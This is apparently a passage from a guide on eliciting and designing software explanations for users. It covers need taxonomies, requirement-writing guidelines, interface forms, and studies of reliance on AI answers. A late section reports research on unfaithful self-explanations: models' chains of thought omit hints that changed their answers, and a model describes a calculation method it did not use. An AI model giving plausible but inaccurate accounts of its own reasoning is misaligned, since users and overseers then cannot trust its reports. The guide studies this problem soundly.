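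The app-review taxonomy is more independent. Three of its five authors were at the University of Cologne, and only Obaidi was at Hannover. It was published before the five categories and is based on English app reviews instead of survey answers. However, Droste and colleagues knew of this taxonomy when they developed their own, so the two are not fully independent.

Sadeghi and colleagues' scheme is older still, but two of its three authors also worked on the app-review taxonomy. They based it on earlier research and on typical situations in smart homes and similar systems, without collecting questions from users. It has four main categories:

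- Training covers what people want to know to learn how to use a system.
- Interaction covers confusing behaviour during use, such as a refused command, a failure or an automatic action the user didn't expect.
- Debugging covers what a developer needs in order to find and fix an error.
- Validation covers what an expert needs in order to check a model, for instance for bias in its training data.

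The last two categories are for experts, which helps explain why surveys of ordinary users don't produce them. The first two correspond roughly to interaction and system behaviour in the scheme by Droste and colleagues. Sadeghi and colleagues also describe earlier work on knowledge-based systems by Gregor and Benbasat, who named the need to learn and a failed expectation as two reasons people want explanations. The distinction between learning to use a system and making sense of what it did therefore appears in several lines of research, and it is the best-supported part of the five categories.

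The case for the other three categories is weaker. Users clearly ask about terms, data and changes to the interface, but researchers outside Hannover haven't always given these subjects their own categories. Unterbusch and colleagues put personal data under business, and none of Sadeghi and colleagues' four main categories is about data. User interface is the least certain of the five. Its share ranges from less than 1% to 21%, and its boundary with interaction seems to shift between studies. Privacy is worth keeping separate even if other researchers group it differently, because the people who can answer privacy questions are often not the ones who know how the software works.

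The papers also cite one another as support, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* says that "other researchers" have applied the taxonomy in practice, but one of the three works it cites is the navigation study, which Droste co-wrote. Droste is also the first author of the Reddit study that Burgath and colleagues cite in support of the coding scheme. Both studies apply the categories to new material, but they can't show whether people outside the group would use the categories in the same way.

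The answers in the indicator survey and the use-case study were also likely to fit the categories, because participants already knew them or had seen examples. Judging by the personnel interviews, this may have little effect on the categories' shares, but it could keep participants from thinking of needs that would reveal a missing category.

The settings are similar too. The personnel and use-case studies were done at German companies, and the other two recruited partly through the notice board in Hannover. None of the four focused on an AI product. Obaidi and colleagues expect that enterprise, safety-critical and public-sector software may bring up further needs, and they mention research that found needs specific to video games. Questions about a model's accuracy or memory could similarly be specific to AI products.

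A team outside this research group can test the five categories on its own data. One person who hasn't read the definitions sorts about 100 users' statements into piles and names each pile. A second person codes the same statements with the five categories and an "other" label. If most piles each fall within a single category, the scheme suits the product. If a pile is spread across several categories, or the statements labelled "other" are often about the same subject, the team should add a category for that pile or subject. For the company with the AI assistant, the most likely additions are how far employees can rely on its answers and what it remembers about them.

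## Turning needs into an explanation interface

### Ranking the needs

A coded list shows what users want to know, but a team can't write every explanation at once. The team can rank the needs by frequency, which works well when the needs have similar consequences. If nine employees can't find one setting and two can't find another, the team should start with the first.

How often a need comes up is a poor guide to its priority when the consequences differ. Suppose 200 employees each lose two minutes a month looking for old chats with the company's AI assistant, which adds up to 80 hours a year, while only two employees have asked who can read the files they upload. The question about files should still come first, because if someone uploads a list of salaries believing it to be private, and the whole department can open it, nobody can undo the disclosure.

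Counts are also least reliable for privacy, because people seldom raise it unprompted and their worries rarely show up in usage logs. A low count is therefore weak evidence that few people need explanations about privacy.

One remedy is for the team to first separate needs that could lead to lasting harm if unanswered, such as lost data or a wrong medical decision, from those that only waste time or cause annoyance. It then ranks each group by frequency. Severity is a matter of judgement, so two people should rate it separately, as they would when coding. They should also rate it again for each product because, as Groen and colleagues note, the priority of each category depends on the context of use and on users' preferences.

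Some explanations belong in the product whatever their rank, because the law may require them even if no users asked for them. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that collects personal data to tell people how it uses the data.

### Choosing between a reply, an explanation and a change

According to Obaidi and colleagues, considering all three possible responses (a reply, an explanation and a change to the system) stops requirements engineers from settling on one solution too early.

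Changing the design is usually best when the design causes the confusion and the team can fix it at reasonable cost. If people can't find their old chats, a clearly labelled menu entry will help more of them than help text about where to look. However, moving things creates new questions for people who knew the old layout.

An explanation in the product suits behaviour that will puzzle many users but has to stay as it is. For example, when an assistant has to refuse access to some folders, a sentence giving the reason saves each user from asking. A direct reply is enough for a question whose answer depends on one person's situation, such as why a particular file disappeared.

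The responses can also be combined. A user who has lost a file needs a reply today, and the next version of the product could warn other users before they delete their files.

### Writing the requirement

A need such as "I don't understand this screen" doesn't tell developers exactly what to build. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi and colleagues offer a guideline for writing explainability requirements. They collected 24 possible properties of a good requirement from eight publications, compared them with interviews with three developers, and asked 20 people with requirements experience to rate 21 of the properties. They selected ten for the guideline.

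| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise, measurable terms and avoid words such as "fast" |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
| Understandability | Use plain language and keep to the same terms |
| Verifiability | Give a criterion that someone can measure, such as a time or a percentage |
| Readability | Choose simple wording |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
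| Singularity | Describe one thing, and split a requirement that has several goals |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "attractive" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and spell out abbreviations |
| Completeness | State who is involved, what triggers the explanation, what the system does and what should result |

Clarity, understandability and readability overlap so much that a writer can treat them as one. The participants often chose correctness as one of the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can tell from the text of a requirement whether it meets the user's actual need.

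The guideline is meant to prevent requirements like one from their study, which called for explanations that would "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand" and suggested tooltips, an introduction for new users, clear error messages and reasons for permissions. Developers rated this requirement the hardest to implement of all those written with the researchers' tool. It doesn't specify which part of the interface is confusing, when an explanation should appear or how to check the result.

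To rewrite it, the team first has to find out what confused the user. Suppose it was the symbols above the app's keypad. The requirement could then read:

*When a user holds a finger on a symbol above the keypad for one second, the app shows the symbol's name and a description of at most 15 words. In a test with ten first-time users, at least nine can state what each symbol does after reading its description.*

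This version covers one problem and states the trigger, the app's response and a measurable result. It could still be a bad idea, because beginners may never think to hold a finger on a symbol, and permanent labels might serve them better. The team can't tell from the guideline which would work better, so it should watch a few beginners use the app before building anything.

Obaidi and colleagues also built a writing tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, checks it against the ten properties and suggests corrections. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. But everyone used the tool second, so practice may explain some of the reduction. The 26 seconds saved are also a small part of the total time if it takes an hour to find out what the user meant.

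Eighteen software developers then compared the two sets of requirements. They found no significant difference in how well the requirements were written or how much they would help with implementation. A study of this size could easily miss a small difference, so this doesn't prove that the two sets were equally good. The six practitioners had also used the guideline when writing by hand, so the study tested the tool and can't show whether the guideline leads to better requirements.

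### Wording a direct reply

*Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on replies to users, recommends short, concrete and polite replies, split into several paragraphs, with the name of a person or team to contact. It advises against emojis, jokes and advertising.

The guideline also sets a target of 40 to 49 on the Flesch index, a readability score based on sentence and word length. Higher scores mean easier text, and on the usual English scale plain English scores about 60 to 70. The target came from a survey of 17 people. Most were under 40, and more than half were confident in their knowledge of software. A team with less experienced users should probably write more simply.

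As with requirements, the researchers had six practitioners write replies by hand and with a tool. Seventeen other people then compared pairs of replies. They preferred the one written with the tool in 117 of 204 comparisons, the one written by hand in 54, and neither in 33. The researchers had given the writers the facts for each reply, so the result is about style and doesn't show that a language model would get the facts right on its own. Obaidi and colleagues cite earlier research in which a chatbot's answers to programming questions were often wrong, yet people sometimes preferred them because they were well written.

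### Interface forms for the five categories

The category of a need helps narrow down which form an explanation inside the product should take. The table gives a suitable form for each category, with invented example texts for the AI assistant.

| Category | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Contextual help beside the control | "Undo restores the calendar entry as it was before the last change." |
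| System behaviour | Answers to "why" and "why not" | "The assistant moved this meeting after reading Dana's e-mail. Thursday was not possible because the room was full." |
| Domain knowledge | A glossary entry that opens from the term | "Agent mode: the assistant carries out several steps without waiting for you." |
| Privacy and security | A data-use notice at the moment the user provides data | "Everyone in this project can open the file. Change access." |
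| User interface | A short change note where the old element used to be | "The attachment button is now under the plus sign." |

These pairings follow from what users want to know in each category. The experiments below mostly concern the second row, so a team should test the other forms on its own users.

Contextual help works best next to the control it explains because people look for help when they are stuck on a task. A tutorial for new users should be easy to skip.

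Answering "why" may not be enough. An assistant may give a good reason for booking Friday and still leave the user wondering why it didn't book Thursday.

A glossary entry should open from the term, since a separate list helps only people who suspect that the word has a special meaning. If many users open the same entry, the team could replace the term with a more familiar one.

Data-use notices should also tell people what they can do. Groen and colleagues argue that privacy explanations should do more than add to users' knowledge, for example by showing them how to control their data. The link for changing access in the table does this. If the notice included only a sentence about who can open the file, a worried user could do nothing except cancel the upload.

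Change notes are easy to overdo. In a survey on explanation formats, one participant asked not to see a "change page" when a browser updates. A one-line note where a button used to be interrupts only the people who look for the button there.

### Detail, format and timing

For that survey, reported in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people how they would like browsers and office programs to explain things, and offered five levels of detail with an example of each. The middle level was the most popular. Its example described in two sentences what an image function does and what the user can adjust. For browsers, 84% chose this level or a lower one, and for office programs 87% did.

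Participants could choose several formats. Short text was the most popular, with 45 of 57 people choosing it for browsers and 38 of 53 for office programs. Video tutorials came second, with 25 for browsers and 32 for office programs. Hardly anyone wanted interactive training or live chat. Participants hadn't tried any of these explanations, so hypothetical bias may have affected their answers.

The researchers also tested participants' knowledge of the software and found no relationship between that knowledge and the level of detail they preferred. A team therefore can't assume that experts want long explanations and beginners want short ones. It is safer to show everyone a short explanation and let them open more detail.

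*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this approach, called progressive disclosure, in which the interface reveals each further layer of information only when the user asks for it. One AI expert interviewed for the paper described giving up when an explanation tool produced 30 plots at once. For the moved meeting, the first layer could be the sentence about Dana's e-mail, the second the e-mail itself, and the third a list of every calendar the assistant checked.

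The right length also depends on the situation. *Identifying Explanation Needs* suggests that people can take in longer explanations when calm, but should get only the essentials when under stress. When an agent asks for permission in the middle of a task, it could state in one line what the command will change and whether the user can reverse it, then give a full explanation after the task is over.

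An explanation can appear automatically or only when the user opens it. Behaviour such as repeated cancelling could trigger an explanation, but it produces many false alarms, so a small "Need help?" button is safer than a window that covers the screen. Showing an explanation automatically makes more sense for warnings about serious harm, because people who don't know about a risk won't ask about it.

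*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reviews which found that most explanations are static, leaving users little chance to ask for anything else. When researchers did add interactive functions, the most common ones let users ask for clarification or test what would happen if something were different. Comparing and filtering were also common, and tables suited these functions particularly well.

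Users should also be able to respond to explanations. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of research on using explanations to help people correct language-processing models, concludes that users find it most frustrating to get an explanation with no way to give feedback. An assistant that explains why it moved a meeting should therefore let the user move it back or correct the assumption behind the change.

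### The costs of explaining more

Explanations take time to read and can make a task harder. The 2021 survey describes an experiment in which people who saw all the internal workings of a model were worse at noticing its mistakes, probably because they had too much information to take in. The experimenters suggested showing such details only on request.

Clinicians had mixed reactions to more detail in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025). Twenty-eight of them diagnosed breast ultrasound images, first alone and then with an AI system. The system first suggested a diagnosis, then added probabilities, then marked the suspected tumour, and finally showed its certainty about different parts of the marked area.

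The clinicians' stress was about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale when the system marked the tumour than when it gave only a suggestion. Stress didn't rise significantly at the other two stages, and mental demand didn't change significantly at any of the three. With six comparisons, a single result of this strength could be due to chance. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the ratings.

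Other research found that explanations made a task easier. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people who worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few attempts, reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than in a baseline phase without them. In the group given explanations as rules, average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 on a 100-point scale, though practice may account for some of this drop. The format of the explanations made little difference to the overall load.

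These results don't support a general rule that explanations burden users. A helpful explanation can save someone more effort than it takes to read. An explanation is more likely to be a burden when it answers a question the user doesn't have. This is likely to happen if the team relied on people who said yes to every explanation they were offered.

### Explanations and reliance on wrong answers

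An explanation can also persuade people to accept a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants didn't know how often Theta was right and never learned whether an answer had been correct.

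The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. "Explanation" here means details that support the answer, which may not describe how the model arrived at it. The first two rows of the table show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how often participants would have been right if Theta had been right 50% or 90% of the time.

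| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants right, if Theta is right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Participants right, if Theta is right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Even so, more than two thirds of participants accepted a wrong answer that came with sources alone. The rates in the second row are high partly because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong.

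The best combination depends on how accurate the assistant is. With these agreement rates, sources alone lead to the most correct answers if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation do better. At 90%, people who accepted every answer would do better still, so reducing reliance shouldn't be a goal in itself. The calculation assumes people would react to a more accurate assistant as they did to Theta, which the experiment didn't test. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but if accepting a wrong answer could injure someone, sources alone may be better even for a fairly accurate assistant.

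Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, participants who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more credible without helping anyone check it.

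Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself: they accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Kim and colleagues suggest that an interface could detect contradictions and highlight them. Highlighting them seems more useful than polishing the text, which could remove the only visible sign that something is wrong.

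Explanations also made people less inclined to ask further questions. When Theta was wrong and gave neither an explanation nor sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. A team that sees fewer questions after adding an explanation may conclude that it has met the need, when it may only have convinced users of something false.

Confidence scores can also affect reliance. In the study by Rezaeian and colleagues, clinicians sensibly trusted the system's suggestions less and took longer over them when its score was below 90%. The researchers also report that diagnostic accuracy fell slightly when scores were high, which they attribute to overreliance. That result is doubtful because they found a drop of 1.5 percentage points significant but a much larger drop for low scores insignificant.

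### Whether a model can explain its own behaviour

The easiest way to handle a "why" question in a chatbot is to have the model generate an answer. That answer will usually sound reasonable, but it may not describe what led to the output. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the output was produced. Users often can't tell the difference. In an earlier part of the study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people who used ChatGPT thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

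A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

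Many language models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether these steps are faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In an earlier test that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

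Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models. The models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They mentioned hints about consistency least often (35.5%), and mentioned hints that appealed to the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters for interface design because many products show users only the final answer.

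These tests have limits. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are. Young notes that different ways of judging the same responses produced overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are also unlike most questions people ask an assistant. And the rates differ so much between models that a team can't assume any of them applies to its own product.

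Self-explanations can still contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, they helped predict what the model would do in similar cases. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. An explanation can therefore reveal something about how a model decides and still leave out what mattered in a particular case.

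Models' statements about their own state are also unreliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that reports such as "I'm uncertain" changed with the wording of the situation, even when the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same. A team shouldn't present such reports as confidence scores.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) recommend treating self-explanations as arguments that people can examine. For instance, a model could list the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also suggest that models could put the results of more faithful methods into plain language, provided something checks the text for invented or missing causes.

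For an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, the most reliable material for an explanation is often the record of what it did. The log may show that it opened Dana's e-mail at 10:02 and moved the meeting at 10:03. A language model can turn this into a sentence, and ordinary software can check that the e-mail and the times exist. But the log doesn't prove that the e-mail caused the change, so the example in the table of interface forms uses "after reading" rather than "because". For the room, the software can report the reason with certainty, since a fixed rule in the booking system ruled out Thursday.

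Developers could test whether the e-mail caused the assistant to move the meeting by running the same task again without the e-mail. They would have to repeat both versions several times. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a language model can respond differently to identical input, and even removing a comma can change the result.

### From 40 needs to three decisions

Suppose the company with the AI assistant has collected and coded 40 needs from its employees. All the figures in this example are invented.

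| What employees want to know | Category | Needs | Likely harm without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where their old chats are | Interaction | 9 | Lost time |
| Why the assistant changed a calendar entry | System behaviour | 6 | Missed meetings |
| How to undo a calendar change | Interaction | 5 | Missed meetings |
| What "agent mode" means | Domain knowledge | 4 | Some confusion |
| Why the same question gets different answers | System behaviour | 3 | Acting on a wrong answer |
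| Where the attachment button went | User interface | 3 | Lost time |
| Who can read uploaded files | Privacy and security | 2 | Disclosure of confidential data |
| What the assistant remembers about them | Privacy and security | 2 | Worry, since only the user can see it |
| Six other questions | Various | 6 | Little |

The team puts the question about uploaded files first because a disclosure could do lasting harm, even though the question is among the least frequent. The two calendar questions come second. They belong to different categories, but employees ask both at the same moment, and together they account for 11 needs. Old chats come third. The team has time for only three decisions, so it leaves the rest for later, including the conflicting answers, which it first needs to investigate.

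**Uploaded files.** The team considers making all uploads private, but employees use them to share documents. Instead, it adds a notice beside the upload button that names the people who can open the file and links to the access settings. The notice appears before every upload because access differs from project to project.

To test the notice, the team gives ten employees three invented documents, one of them a salary list, and asks them to upload each where only the right people can see it. At least nine employees should place all three correctly. This is a better test than asking them whether they understood the notice. Nine successes out of ten is consistent with a true success rate of about 60% to 98%, so the team should repeat the test with more people before relying on the notice for highly confidential files.

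After each calendar change, the assistant shows a card with the old and new times, a link to the message it read beforehand, and an "Undo" button. This combines an explanation with a change to the system. The card's text comes from the log, and the assistant doesn't add reasons of its own.

The team has to test whether the card helps people catch mistakes. Twenty employees each review eight changes in a practice calendar, four of which are wrong. Half see the full card, and the others see only the new time and the "Undo" button. The team counts how many of the 40 wrong changes each group reverses and how many of the 40 right ones it keeps. If the full-card group reverses 30 wrong changes and the other group 20, while both keep most of the right ones, the card is probably worth having. If the full-card group reverses fewer wrong changes than the other group, the card is making wrong changes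 look convincing, and the team should redesign it even if employees say they like it.

**Old chats.** The team finds that the list of old chats is hidden under the user's profile picture, so it adds a "Chat history" entry to the main menu instead of writing an explanation.

The team then asks 20 employees who rarely use the assistant to find a chat from the previous week. Ten use the old menu and ten use the new one, and the team records how many in each group succeed within 30 seconds without help. After the release, it checks whether questions about old chats become less common among both new and existing users. If they don't, people may be looking for chats by subject, and adding a search box to the menu entry would help more than renaming it.
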